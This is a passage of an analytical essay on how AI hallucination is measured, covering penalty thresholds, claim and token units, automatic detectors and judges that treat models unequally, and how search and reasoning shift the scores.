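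In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple way to reduce hallucination in Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using SimpleQA's short factual questions. The model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Without a stated rubric, this reduced errors but also accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With the rubric stated, the method improved every model's score at penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9.

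The result at penalty 0 is less impressive than it sounds because it comes from a different method. Abstaining can't help there, so the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers instead. The other results support their claim about incentives, but they nearly follow from the arithmetic, since a method that gives up some right answers to have fewer wrong ones will score better once the penalty for wrong answers is high enough.

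Without the consistency check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have done better by declining every question. They abstained more as the threshold rose, but still answered far too many questions.

### Whether models follow a stated threshold

An open rubric works only if the model can estimate how likely it is to be right and compare that estimate with the threshold in the question. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested this on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. GPT-4o abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but it was far too cautious. When it was 80% confident and the threshold was about 46%, it declined half the time, whereas a model following the rule would always have answered.

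Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found a worse problem in smaller models. Their abstention rate rose sharply when the prompt told them to either answer or abstain, but then barely changed with the threshold. The main experiment used 1,000 short factual questions and 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from different stages of training. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on an average of 20% of questions. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", abstention rose to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but it fell by less than one percentage point.

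Without the added line, the higher threshold lowered the models' abstention rate by 5.5 points. In some versions, the models treated up to 40% of the questions inconsistently, for example by refusing at a low threshold and answering at a higher one. A model that follows the rule can't do this if its confidence stays the same.

Moon tested whether the models would use the threshold if they knew how likely an answer was to be correct. The models received that probability along with the threshold, and had to either give the answer or abstain. They still barely used the threshold, averaging about 0.04 on a measure where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold.

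These are small models, and the four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested did respond to the threshold, so Moon's results don't show that open rubrics will fail for better models. But a tester can't take a rise in abstention as evidence that a model is weighing the stakes, since one line about reply format can have a much larger effect. A poor score on an open rubric could also reflect trouble following numerical instructions rather than hallucination.

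The tester could instead ask for the model's confidence and apply the threshold outside the model. The number of questions answered then can't increase as the threshold rises. Moon tried this after adjusting the confidence figures to match how often the models were right. At a threshold of 50%, it clearly beat letting the models decide whether to abstain. But when Moon made the adjustment on one set of questions, TriviaQA, and applied it to another, PopQA, the method did worse than the models' own decisions at a threshold of 75%. If a uniform score relied on such an adjustment, testers would probably need to redo it for each new set of questions.

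### Counting errors in long answers

So far each response has been right, wrong or a refusal. But a biography or a medical explanation can contain dozens of claims, some true and some false, so the tester also has to choose what unit to score, such as the whole response or each claim.

Suppose each claim a model makes has a 5% chance of being false, independently of the others. If its answers contain two claims each, about 10% of them will include at least one falsehood. If they contain 20 claims each, about 64% will. Scoring a model by the share of its answers that contain a falsehood therefore penalizes longer answers, even when the error rate per claim is the same.

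Counting claims has the opposite weakness, because a model can lower its error rate by adding true claims. An answer with ten claims, two of them false, has a rate of 20%. Adding ten obvious truths cuts the rate to 10%, but the answer still contains the same two false claims and takes longer to read. Counting tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model writes, has this weakness too. It also weights each error by its length, so an invented anecdote of a hundred tokens would count fifty times as much as a wrong dose of two tokens.

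Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, show how much the unit can matter. They tested 11 open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on about 51,000 questions in 30 languages. GPT-4 wrote the questions from Wikipedia articles, and a trained detector compared each answer with the relevant article and marked the hallucinated tokens.

Since the detector makes mistakes, the researchers corrected its counts using two measures of its performance. Precision is the share of flagged tokens that really are hallucinated, and recall is the share of hallucinated tokens that the detector flags. The corrected rate is:

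hallucination rate = 100 × (precision × flagged tokens)/(recall × all tokens)

If the detector flags 1,000 of 10,000 tokens with a precision of 0.6, about 600 of the flagged tokens are hallucinated. If its recall is 0.75, those 600 are three quarters of all the hallucinated tokens, so the total is about 800 and the hallucination rate is about 8%.

The models wrote longer answers in languages with more training text, and those answers contained more hallucinated tokens. But the hallucination rate per token had essentially no correlation with answer length across languages (−0.05), and none with the amount of text available in a language. The rate was lowest in Sindhi, at 5.8%, although Sindhi has only about 18,000 Wikipedia articles, and highest in Hebrew, at 16.8%. Counting hallucinated tokens without adjusting for answer length would make the models appear to hallucinate most in the languages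 with the most training text.

The Sindhi result is hard to accept without more evidence. The researchers had human labels only for Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. For the other 25 languages, they measured the detector's precision and recall on errors that GPT-4 had inserted on purpose. The two methods gave similar estimates in the five languages with human labels (a correlation of 0.83), but all five have plenty of training text, so this is only weak evidence of how well the correction works in Sindhi.

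Two other studies disagree with the finding about languages. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (Thoresen and Smart, 2026) counted answers with at least one hallucination in English, Danish, German and Icelandic. It found consistently higher rates in languages with less training text, especially Icelandic, where the smallest model hallucinated in up to 60% of its answers. The disagreement isn't limited to studies that count whole answers, because *Multilingual hallucination gaps* (Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi, 2024) checked biographies in 19 languages claim by claim and also found differences between languages with much and little training text. The three studies used different models, tasks, languages and units, and any of these could explain the disagreement. Scoring one set of answers per answer, per claim and per token would show how much the unit contributes.

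None of these units counts what an answer leaves out, and Obaid ul Islam and colleagues deliberately measured only whether the content was correct. Leaving out a doubtful claim is a small abstention, so a tester could handle it in the same way, by scoring an answer as its number of true claims minus λ times its number of false ones. If one answer has 30 true claims and 6 false ones, and another has 12 true and 1 false, the longer answer scores higher if λ is below 3.6. The tester would have to count only claims that help answer the question, because otherwise a model could raise its score by adding obvious truths.

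### One penalty or a curve

A publisher who wants a single score could fix λ by convention, and there is a decent argument for setting it at 1. A publisher who doesn't know what threshold readers want could give equal weight to every t from 0 to 1. If a right answer gains 1 − t points at each threshold and a wrong one loses t, the penalty stays at t/(1 − t) times the reward. Averaged over all thresholds, a right answer then gains half a point and a wrong one loses half a point. For a fixed set of answers, the average score is half the net score that Artificial Analysis publishes.

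This is less neutral than it looks, because equal weight on every penalty from 0 to 9 would express ignorance just as naturally, and it would give an average penalty of 4.5. Readers' thresholds aren't evenly distributed either. Someone brainstorming names for a quiz team might be happy with a threshold of 20%, and a pharmacist might want 99%, for which λ is 99. Kalai and colleagues similarly object that the net score's threshold of 50% isn't appropriate everywhere, though they think the score is arguably better than accuracy.

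If models report probabilities, the publisher can average over thresholds in a more principled way. Moon points out that proper scoring rules, under which a forecaster does best by reporting its real estimate, are mixtures of scores at single thresholds. Weighting every threshold equally gives the Brier score (the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome), apart from scaling and a term that depends only on whether the answer was right. The result is again one number, but the publisher decides how much each threshold counts by choosing the rule, and so still chooses λ for the reader.

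The alternative is to publish a curve that shows each model's score at every λ. For a test with a hidden rubric, this requires no new testing, because each model's curve is a straight line that depends only on its shares of right and wrong answers. Artificial Analysis could therefore let readers choose their own penalty. Readers wouldn't need to choose it precisely. Fable 5.1 and Carbon change places at a threshold of roughly 35%, so a reader comparing the two only has to know whether they want a model to be more or less sure than that.

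A regulator who wants a legal limit would have to pick one point on the curve. Using a single point seems defensible if the limit covers one use, such as questions about doses, where experts could agree on a threshold of, say, 95%. It is much harder to defend for all uses of all models, because the choice of λ would decide which of two companies' models passed.

With an open rubric, the tester has to rerun the test at each threshold because the answers may change. Comparing the runs can help explain a low score. Suppose a model gets 70 questions right and 20 wrong when told the threshold is 50%. When told it is 75%, where λ is 3, the model gets 50 right and 15 wrong and scores 50 − 45 = 5. Its earlier answers would have scored 70 − 60 = 10 at the same penalty, so at least part of its low score comes from how it decides when to answer rather than from what it knows.

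## Whether the scorer treats every model alike

Any formula that combines right answers, wrong answers and refusals depends on correct labels. When a test asks for a name or a date, the scorer can compare each answer with a key. Summaries and long answers have no such key, so most tests use software to identify what is false, and the software makes mistakes. The ranking would usually stay the same if these mistakes were equally common on every model's output, but if the software makes more of them on one model's output than on another's, two equally truthful models can get quite different scores.

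### How automatic scorers work

Suppose a source contains the sentence "The bridge opened in 1932 after eight years of work", and a model summarizes it as "The bridge opened in 1923 after eight years of work."

The simplest scorers count shared words. Nine of the summary's ten words appear in the source, so it scores 90% despite the wrong date. An accurate paraphrase, "Building it took eight years, and traffic first crossed in 1932", shares only four of its 11 words and scores 36%. Word overlap therefore favors models that copy over models that rephrase. Scorers that compare the meanings of words instead of their spelling handle paraphrases better but may miss a wrong digit.

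An entailment classifier is a smaller model that estimates the probability that one passage follows from another. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) describes a typical scorer that uses one. A language model splits the output into claims, the program finds the source passage closest to each claim, and the classifier estimates the probability that the passage supports the claim. The hallucination score is one minus the average of these probabilities. If three claims get probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.10, the average is 0.65 and the score is 0.35.

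A question-answering check turns the summary into questions and compares the summary's answers with those in the source. For the question "When did the bridge open?", the summary might give 1923 and the source 1932. A vague summary yields few questions.

Claim-by-claim search works when no source is supplied. Cherif's version retrieves five passages for each claim, multiplies the probability that each passage supports the claim by a rating of the passage's relevance, and keeps the highest product. If the best passage for a true claim has a support probability of 0.9 and a relevance of 0.8, the claim gets 0.72 and counts as 28% hallucinated. A model that writes about obscure subjects could therefore get a worse score just because the search finds poor passages.

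The last kind of scorer is a language model acting as judge, and its scores depend heavily on its instructions. Kulkarni and colleagues gave their judge five options and counted two as hallucination: the response conflicts with the reference, or it agrees with the reference but adds something. They applied this rule even to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions. That test is meant to measure factuality, so a true addition does no harm. Under their rule, a verbose model would score worse than a terse one with the same factual knowledge.

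### Agreement with human labels

Only one of the two parts of Kulkarni and colleagues' study checks the scorers against labels, using two existing datasets. Begin contains conversations in which a model had to rely on supplied facts, with human labels for each response. HaluEval pairs correct responses to dialogue and questions with hallucinated ones that ChatGPT wrote. The table gives each scorer's weighted F1 (random labels score 0.50 to 0.56).

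| Scorer | Begin: CMU-DoG | Begin: TopicalChat | Begin: Wizard of Wikipedia | HaluEval: dialogue | HaluEval: questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge ("GPT-4") | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Combination of five scorers | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Entailment classifier (Critic) | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Similarity of meaning (K-BertScore) | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
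| Question-answering check (Q²) | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Consistency evaluator (UniEval) | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.54 |

The judge has the best average, but Q² beats it by 21 points on HaluEval's questions and is the worst scorer on all three Begin sets. K-BertScore, Q² and the consistency evaluator give a number instead of a verdict, and the researchers chose the cutoff that produced the best F1, which makes these scorers look better than they are. On a measure that needs no cutoff, the consistency evaluator averages 0.50, no better than guessing. The paper calls its judge GPT-4, but its appendix identifies it as GPT-4o-mini, a smaller, cheaper model, so a full-size model might have done better.

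In the second part, the researchers had 37 open models from five families answer TruthfulQA's questions and continue conversations from a collection called FaithDial. The models had 125 million to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The scorers sometimes disagreed. Among the main scorers, only the judge showed an effect of model size on both datasets, while K-BertScore gave some larger models worse scores. K-BertScore also penalized the Gemma models for abstaining, while the judge and Critic gave them good scores.

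None of the human labels cover these 37 models. The labeled responses came from ChatGPT and older systems such as GPT-2 and T5. The study therefore shows that scorers disagree about the 37 models, but not which scorer is right about any of them. The models are also old by now, with the newest from the Llama 3 and Phi-3 generations of 2024.

Newer work hasn't settled which kind of scorer is best. Cherif compared six scorers on four open models. The entailment classifier did best, with an average AUROC of 0.88. AUROC is the chance that a scorer rates a randomly chosen hallucinated response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing would give 0.5. His judge, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.55. But the comparison uses only 24 questions, eight in each of three subjects, and a scorer can easily get a perfect result on eight answers by luck.

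Cherif also proposes a composite called HalluScore, on which higher is better:

HalluScore = (1 − error rate)^0.4 × coherence^0.3 × (1 − fabrication rate)^0.3

The error rate is the share of claims that contradict known facts, and the fabrication rate is the share that no source supports. Coherence is the average similarity between the sentences of a response. If two responses each have an error rate and a fabrication rate of 10%, but one has a coherence of 0.9 and the other 0.6, they score 0.90 and 0.80. The second is just as truthful but scores lower because its sentences are less alike, so a model that repeats itself has an advantage.

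The evidence that HalluScore matches expert judgment is too weak a basis for ranking models. The score correlates with expert ratings at r = 0.41, so it accounts for about 17% of the variation in them. With 24 questions, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.01 to 0.70. Cherif also chose the weights to maximize this correlation, and the experts rated overall quality rather than hallucination alone.

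### Summaries that detectors find hard

Vectara's leaderboard has used several versions of a trained detector called HHEM. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) tested HHEM and other scorers on four sets of human-labelled summaries. (RAG is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from retrieved documents.) Most of the researchers worked at Vectara and, to their credit, reported unflattering results.

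These results are in balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hallucinated summaries that a detector flags and the share of clean summaries that it passes. Guessing gets 50%. When HHEM-2.1-Open, the public version of HHEM, judged whole summaries, it got 77% on output from models that predate ChatGPT, 69% on summaries of meetings and 53% on a set called FaithBench. It got 64% on a fourth set, RAGTruth, although its training had included other examples from that set. GPT-4o with a well-chosen prompt averaged 77% across the four sets, compared with 66% for HHEM. HHEM did best on the oldest models' summaries, which is a bad sign for a score meant to cover future models, though the sets also differ in their source texts.

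*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) is difficult on purpose. It took summaries by ten models from eight families and kept the articles on which five popular detectors disagreed most. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, labeled 660 summaries, with two or three people on each. The best detector, GPT-4-Turbo, reached a balanced accuracy of 58%, much lower than it would reach on ordinary summaries. Selecting articles this way also put HHEM and the other detectors used in the selection at a disadvantage.

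People also found these summaries hard to judge. Annotators working alone sometimes agreed no more often than they would by chance. After discussion, their agreement rose to 0.75 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement, but only for the clearest labels. Bao and colleagues therefore separated "unwanted" hallucinations from "benign" ones, which go beyond the source but a reader would accept, and from "questionable" ones, on which people disagree.

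Tamber and colleagues built FaithJudge to score this material more accurately. Before judging a summary, OpenAI's o3-mini model reads the other nine models' summaries of the same article, with human annotations of the errors in each. Balanced accuracy on FaithBench rises from 69% for the best judge without such examples to 84%. This is a large improvement, but the comparison leaves out the 151 of 750 summaries with benign or questionable labels. When those count as hallucinated, FaithJudge gets 78%. The method also works only on articles that already have several human-annotated summaries, so a tester can't easily replace the articles once developers have trained on them.

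### Why average accuracy is not enough

Suppose that two models each hallucinate in 10% of their summaries, and that a detector catches 70% of those cases for both. It wrongly flags 5% of the first model's clean summaries and 15% of the second's. The measured rates are:

- First model: 10% × 70% + 90% × 5% = 11.5%
- Second model: 10% × 70% + 90% × 15% = 20.5%

The second model looks nearly twice as bad as the first, though the two are equally truthful. If the detector were tested on both models together, its single accuracy figure would look respectable and would not show that it treats them differently.

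False alarms matter more as models improve. If a model hallucinates in only 2% of its summaries, the detector that catches 70% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 5% of accurate summaries will flag 6.3% of the total. More than three quarters of those flags will be mistakes. A ranking of very good models could then mostly reflect which models' writing styles trigger false alarms.

FaithBench suggests how such differences arise. About 21% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries had a benign addition but nothing worse, compared with 8% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's. Claude ranks fourth of ten when only unwanted hallucinations count, but ties for seventh when every label counts. FaithJudge flagged 40% of summaries with benign labels and 13% of fully consistent ones. If those rates held for every model, and a tester considered benign additions harmless, FaithJudge's false-alarm rate would be about 29% for Claude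 and 18% for GPT-3.5. These estimates are rough because the two papers used slightly different sets and rules for combining labels. Still, they show how a scorer that treats each type of summary the same way can be harder on one model than on another.

Other apparent evidence of unequal treatment is weaker. FaithJudge flagged fewer summaries by Command-R, Mistral and Qwen than the annotators had labeled as containing unwanted hallucinations. But those three models had the most unwanted hallucinations, so a detector that missed the same share for every model would undercount theirs the most.

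*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a larger comparison, gives clearer evidence that scorers work better on some models than others. It tested 16 scorers on 17 datasets, mostly using four open models. Many of these scorers use signs of uncertainty in the tested model instead of comparing its output with a source. The table gives the AUROC, in percent, of five of them on question answering.

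| Scorer's evidence | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between repeated answers (SelfCheck-BERT) | 72.9 | 71.2 | 62.1 | 60.3 |
| Probability the model gave its words (perplexity) | 76.0 | 71.2 | 66.6 | 67.2 |
| The model's verdict on its own answer | 71.6 | 68.5 | 76.9 | 73.9 |
| Internal activity, first method (SEP) | 81.0 | 65.8 | 64.8 | 72.9 |
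| Internal activity, second method (MIND) | 77.5 | 78.4 | 75.4 | 78.3 |

Comparing repeated answers works about ten points better on the Llama models than on the Qwen models, while asking the model to check itself works better on Qwen. If a scorer's AUROC differs between two models, its sensitivity and false-alarm rate can't both be the same for the two models at every cutoff. MIND's performance varies much less between models, but it needs access to the model's internal activity, which companies that sell closed models don't usually provide, so it couldn't score every model.

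The labels in OpenHalDet come from GPT-4o-mini rather than people. Li and colleagues had it compare each response with reference answers, and they dropped the abstentions. Kulkarni and colleagues used the same model as their judge, though reference answers make judging easier. Some of the differences in the table could come from GPT-4o-mini's mistakes, or from one model's errors being easier to spot.

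### What happens when the judge changes

Tamber and colleagues had three models judge one another and themselves. The table shows how many of each model's 511 responses each judge flagged.

| Model tested | Judged by o3-mini | Judged by Gemini 2.0 Flash | Judged by Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 52 | 31 | 71 |
| o3-mini | 64 | 29 | 94 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 105 | 72 | 110 |

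The hallucination rate of o3-mini is 12.5%, 5.7% or 18.4%, depending on the judge. If a contract required a rate below 10%, o3-mini would meet the requirement with one judge and fail it with the other two. The ranking of the models is more stable than their rates. Llama comes last with every judge, but Gemini and o3-mini swap places when Gemini is the judge.

Testers worry that judges favor models from their own family, perhaps because they are more likely to accept familiar phrasing. These results show no crude favoritism, because Gemini ranks o3-mini slightly ahead of itself and Llama ranks itself last. Llama may still favor itself mildly. It is the harshest judge, but it flags only 5 more of its own responses than o3-mini does, compared with 19 more of Gemini's and 30 more of o3-mini's. The smaller gap could also arise because Llama's errors are obvious, so both judges agree on them.

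Results from three models can't show whether a judge favors its own family, and neither can a larger table of the same kind. A judge might flag few of its own family's responses because it is biased or because those models make few errors. To find out which, a tester needs human labels for each family's responses and must check whether the judge misses more errors in its own family's output than in the rest. Answer keys reduce the risk of favoritism because the judge only checks whether an answer such as "1932" matches the reference.

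Google's FACTS grounding test uses several judges from different companies for this reason. When Tamber and colleagues had their three judges vote, balanced accuracy was 0.7 to 3.1 points higher than the best single judge's on three of four datasets. Voting should cancel a bias that only one judge has, but it won't correct a mistake that all of them make, such as treating every confident sentence as true.

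### Correcting the score

If a tester knows how often a detector errs on a given model, arithmetic can recover the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate)/(sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

This works out to (11.5 − 5)/(70 − 5), or 10%, for the first imaginary model and (20.5 − 15)/(70 − 15), also 10%, for the second.

The correction works only with the detector's error rates on the model being tested. If the tester used the first model's 5% false-alarm rate for the second, the result would be (20.5 − 5)/(70 − 5), or about 24%, which is further from the true rate than the uncorrected 20.5%. The correction that Obaid ul Islam and colleagues used for their 30 languages is even harder to apply to another model, because it relies on precision, the share of flags that are right. Precision depends on the model's own hallucination rate as well as on the detector, and here it would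 be 61% for the first model and 34% for the second.

Error rates also change with the task. FaithJudge's false-alarm rate on FaithBench is 13%, but on questions from RAGTruth it flagged only one of 139 answers by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Putting the FaithBench figures into the formula would give Gemini an impossible hallucination rate of about −18%, so FaithJudge must raise far fewer false alarms on the RAGTruth questions than on FaithBench's hard summaries.

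Measuring the detector's error rates for every new model takes a lot of human work. Estimating a sensitivity of 70% to within 5 points requires about 320 hallucinated outputs. If the model hallucinates 10% of the time, people would have to read about 3,200 outputs to find that many. But with 3,200 human labels, a tester could calculate the hallucination rate to within about one point without the detector.

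Testers can do less labeling if people check some of the outputs that the detector flagged and some that it passed, then weight each group's result by the group's size. For the second imaginary model, 200 labels from each group would give the true rate to within about 2.5 points. A plain random sample would need about 550 labels for the same precision, so using the detector saves only about a quarter of the labeling.

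### A theoretical limit on detection

Better software might eventually make such checks unnecessary, and a theoretical result from 2025 bears on what that software would need to learn from. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Montasser and colleagues assume that the set of true statements is unknown but belongs to a known collection of possible sets. A detector has access to the model and receives true statements one at a time. It must eventually settle permanently on the right answer to whether the model produces anything false.

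They prove that a detector can do this only if it could also identify the real set from the true examples, which is impossible for most collections. Suppose the model can produce an endless series of statements, and the detector has seen the first thousand confirmed as true. Those thousand may be the only truths, in which case the model hallucinates, or the whole series may be true. Confirming more statements doesn't settle the question, because the truths could still end with the last one confirmed.

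The result changes when the detector receives examples that experts have labeled as false. It can then classify the model as truthful until it receives a labeled falsehood that the model would produce. This works for any countable collection if every falsehood eventually appears with its label.

The theorem concerns whether a detector can reach a perfect verdict after unlimited time, so it doesn't show that practical detectors must be bad. A detector that was right 99% of the time would fall short of that standard and still be extremely useful. The theorem also assumes that every statement is either true or false and that the truth never changes. A grounded test is easier than the theorem's task in one respect, because the detector can check the source. The practical lesson is that detectors need labeled mistakes as well as correct text, which fits the improvement FaithJudge gets from annotated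 errors.

### How defenders of automatic scoring reply

People who run automatic leaderboards mostly accept that their scorers make mistakes, but they reply mainly that human labeling is too slow and expensive. By 2025 Vectara's leaderboard covered more than 130 models and usually added new ones as soon as they came out, which no panel of annotators could match. Tamber and colleagues also found mistakes in the FaithBench labels, and they argue that some of FaithJudge's apparent errors may be the annotators' own. They expect to switch to stronger judges as they become available. That should improve accuracy, but the table of three judges shows that it would also change every model's score, so the publisher would have to score the old models again.

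Defenders can also argue that buyers need an accurate ranking of models more than accurate hallucination rates. Ten models make 45 pairs, and FaithJudge ordered 39 of them the same way as the human labels. That is a good result, though FaithJudge had human annotations of the same articles to work from. In the same comparison, Vectara's HHEM leaderboard matched only 29 pairs, and guessing would match about 22. An earlier edition of the leaderboard did better against the original FaithBench labels, reversing about six pairs.

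This defense is reasonable when models' scores are far apart. All three judges agreed that Llama 4 Maverick hallucinated most, and a buyer could rely on that without knowing its exact rate. The defense is much weaker for models a few points apart, because a difference in false alarms could easily account for the gap. In those cases, a publisher could have people label a few hundred outputs from each leading model and list models as tied when the labels don't show a clear difference.

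## Whether a score carries over to models that reason, search and act

Even with perfect labels, a leaderboard may compare systems that work in very different ways. Some models answer immediately from memory. Others write out pages of reasoning first, search the web, or carry out a task such as booking a flight.

### Questions that are harder for one kind of model

Comparing their scores requires measurement invariance, the condition that models with the same amount of the property get the same expected score, whatever kind of model they are. If θ is a model's level, g is the kind of model and E is the expected value, the condition is:

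E(score | θ, g) = E(score | θ)

A single question can have an equivalent problem, called differential item functioning, when it is harder for one group than for another of equal ability. A mathematics problem about cricket scores might be harder for pupils who have never seen the game, even if their mathematics is just as good. Lower scores on that problem could also mean that the group is weaker at mathematics, so examiners compare pupils who did equally well on the rest of the paper.

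Base models such as GPT-2 continue text instead of following instructions. If a tester writes, "When did the bridge open? If you don't know, say so," a base model may respond with another quiz question. If the tester marks that response wrong, the score reflects how the model handles instructions rather than what it knows about the bridge.

Search is harder to deal with. Suppose a model's level equals the difficulty of every question on a test, so it gets half of them right. Search then makes half the questions two units easier and leaves the rest unchanged. The formula from item response theory, with a slope of 1, predicts that the model now gets 88% of the first half right and 50% of the second, or 69% overall. A tester who assumed the questions work alike for all models would place the model 0.8 units higher than before and expect it to get 69% on both halves. Its actual scores are 19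 points above that on one half and 19 points below on the other, so every question would look unfair, either too easy or too hard for this model.

The tester can't determine from the data which half is the fair one. Search added nothing to the model's level if the unchanged half is fair, and two units if the other half is. Someone has to decide whether search is part of the ability or outside help.

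Researchers who test models in more than one language have met the same difficulty. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) gives the same models a benchmark in several languages and checks whether the questions keep the same order of difficulty. It doesn't run a standard analysis of differential item functioning, because that requires groups matched on ability, and the language itself changes how well the models do. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) compares each model's answers to the same items in Chinese and English. It also doesn't call the differences differential item functioning, since it hasn't adjusted for an underlying trait.

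When only a few questions work differently between groups, testers can set them aside. *Two-sided receptivity to conversational AI agents in online dating* (2026), a survey of people in two languages, found two questions that worked differently in the English version. It advises users either to estimate those two separately for each language or to compare the languages on the remaining questions. Setting questions aside is less useful for comparing models with and without search, because the questions that work alike in both cases are mostly those where search doesn't help, such as summarizing a supplied article. A comparison limited to them would leave out the benefit of searching.

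### What a closed-book question measures with search on

Suppose a tester asks for the birthday of a little-known chemist. A model without search has to remember the date or recognize that it can't. A model with search has to write a sensible query, choose the right person's page and copy the date correctly. It can fail by choosing a page about someone with the same name, an error that has little to do with what it learned in training. "I don't know" also changes meaning, from "I don't remember" to "I couldn't find it".

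If a web page has the wrong date and the model copies it accurately, the answer is false but faithful to its source, and a factuality test would count it as a hallucination. In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) define hallucination as a lack of support from either training or supplied documents, and they treat poor retrieval as a separate failure.

Search can also make a closed-book test too easy to be useful. Fan and colleagues cite a score of 95.1% for GPT-5, in thinking mode with web search, on SimpleQA's short factual questions. About 3% of the questions contain errors, so that is close to the highest possible score.

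Charts from OpenAI show a similar narrowing on FActScore, which checks long answers claim by claim. With browsing off, seven models had hallucination rates from 3.7% to 37.7%. With browsing on, OpenAI charted only five of them, and their rates ranged from 1.0% to 5.7%. The omission of two models may explain some of the narrowing, but a large difference between models without search could nearly disappear with it.

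A tester can measure the effect of search only by putting the same questions to the same model with search on and off. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* instead compares the closed-book and search tests in FACTS. Those tests use different questions, so the 43-point gap between Claude 4.5 Opus's scores doesn't measure how much search helped.

### Search reverses the ranking in HalluHard

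HalluHard makes the proper comparison for two models. It has 950 opening questions: 250 on legal cases, 250 on research papers, 250 on medical guidelines and 200 on programming. A second language model plays the user and writes follow-ups, so every conversation has three turns. The tested model must cite a source for each factual claim, except in programming.

A judge based on GPT-5-mini then extracts the claims and looks up their sources, including the full text of PDFs. A claim fails on reference if the source doesn't exist or the citation is wrong, and on content if the source doesn't fully support the claim. Either failure makes the claim a hallucination. For programming, the judge instead looks for invented packages, functions or arguments, and counts the whole response as a hallucination if it finds even one.

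To save money, Fan and colleagues scored only 100 of the opening questions in each of the first three subjects, with up to five claims per response, but they used all 200 in programming. The table gives hallucination rates as percentages of claims in the first three rows and of responses in the fourth.

| Subject | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search |
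|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
| Research questions | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
| Programming | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
| Average | 53.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 | 30.2 |

Search halves Opus's average, from 60% to 30%. It also reverses the order of Opus and GPT-5.2 in every subject, which matters more for a uniform score. In law, research and medicine, GPT-5.2 does better from memory and Opus does better with search. In programming, Opus does better from memory and GPT-5.2 does better with search. The legal result with search is close enough to be a tie, but the gaps in research and medicine are about 20 points.

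A tester therefore can't estimate a model's hallucination rate with search by measuring the rate without search and subtracting a fixed amount. These models are from late 2025 and their exact rates are already outdated, but nothing suggests that newer models all gain equally from search.

Two of the eight rates rose with search: GPT-5.2's on law, by 2.1 points, and Opus's on programming, by 3.3. With about 1,500 legal claims and 600 programming responses, increases of that size could easily be due to chance. The average is also odd because it combines percentages of claims with percentages of responses.

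On the research questions, search brought reference failures down to similar levels in both models, but it reduced content failures much more for Opus than for GPT-5.2. Opus's reference failures fell from 38.6% of claims to 7.0%, and its content failures from 83.9% to 29.5%. GPT-5.2's reference failures fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but its content failures only fell from 73.8% to 51.6%. Among claims with a correct reference, the source failed to support what Opus wrote in about 74% of cases without search and 24% with it. For GPT-5.2, the figures are about 66% and 49%.

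Fan and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the models couldn't open PDFs from the links they found. They also found that Claude cited more encyclopedias and GPT more research papers. If encyclopedias are easier to read and describe, some of Opus's advantage comes from its choice of sources, and a researcher who needs the original papers might benefit less.

The judge fails even a true claim if the cited paper supports only part of it or the citation has the wrong year, so these rates don't show that 84% of what Opus wrote about research was false. Without search, HalluHard largely tests whether a model can cite from memory. This is fair to test, since a made-up citation can mislead a lawyer or a doctor, but it is very different from testing whether a model's statements are true.

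The judge adds some uncertainty. It agreed with human labels on 97% of references and 88% of content decisions, but the check used only ten responses about research. Although the procedure was meant for every model, it didn't cover several current ones with search. Fan and colleagues left out Gemini with search because the judge couldn't open the links that Gemini's search returned, and they left out search for open-weight models because those models' interfaces didn't include it.

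### Reasoning, later turns and little-known facts

Reasoning models write intermediate steps before they answer, and users can often choose how much reasoning they do. On HalluHard's legal questions, GPT-5.2 hallucinated in 46.4% of claims with no reasoning, 28.8% with low effort, 33.5% with medium and 25.7% with high. Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every level tested. The two models hallucinate about equally often at their lowest settings, but at their highest, GPT-5.2 hallucinates a little over half as often as Opus.

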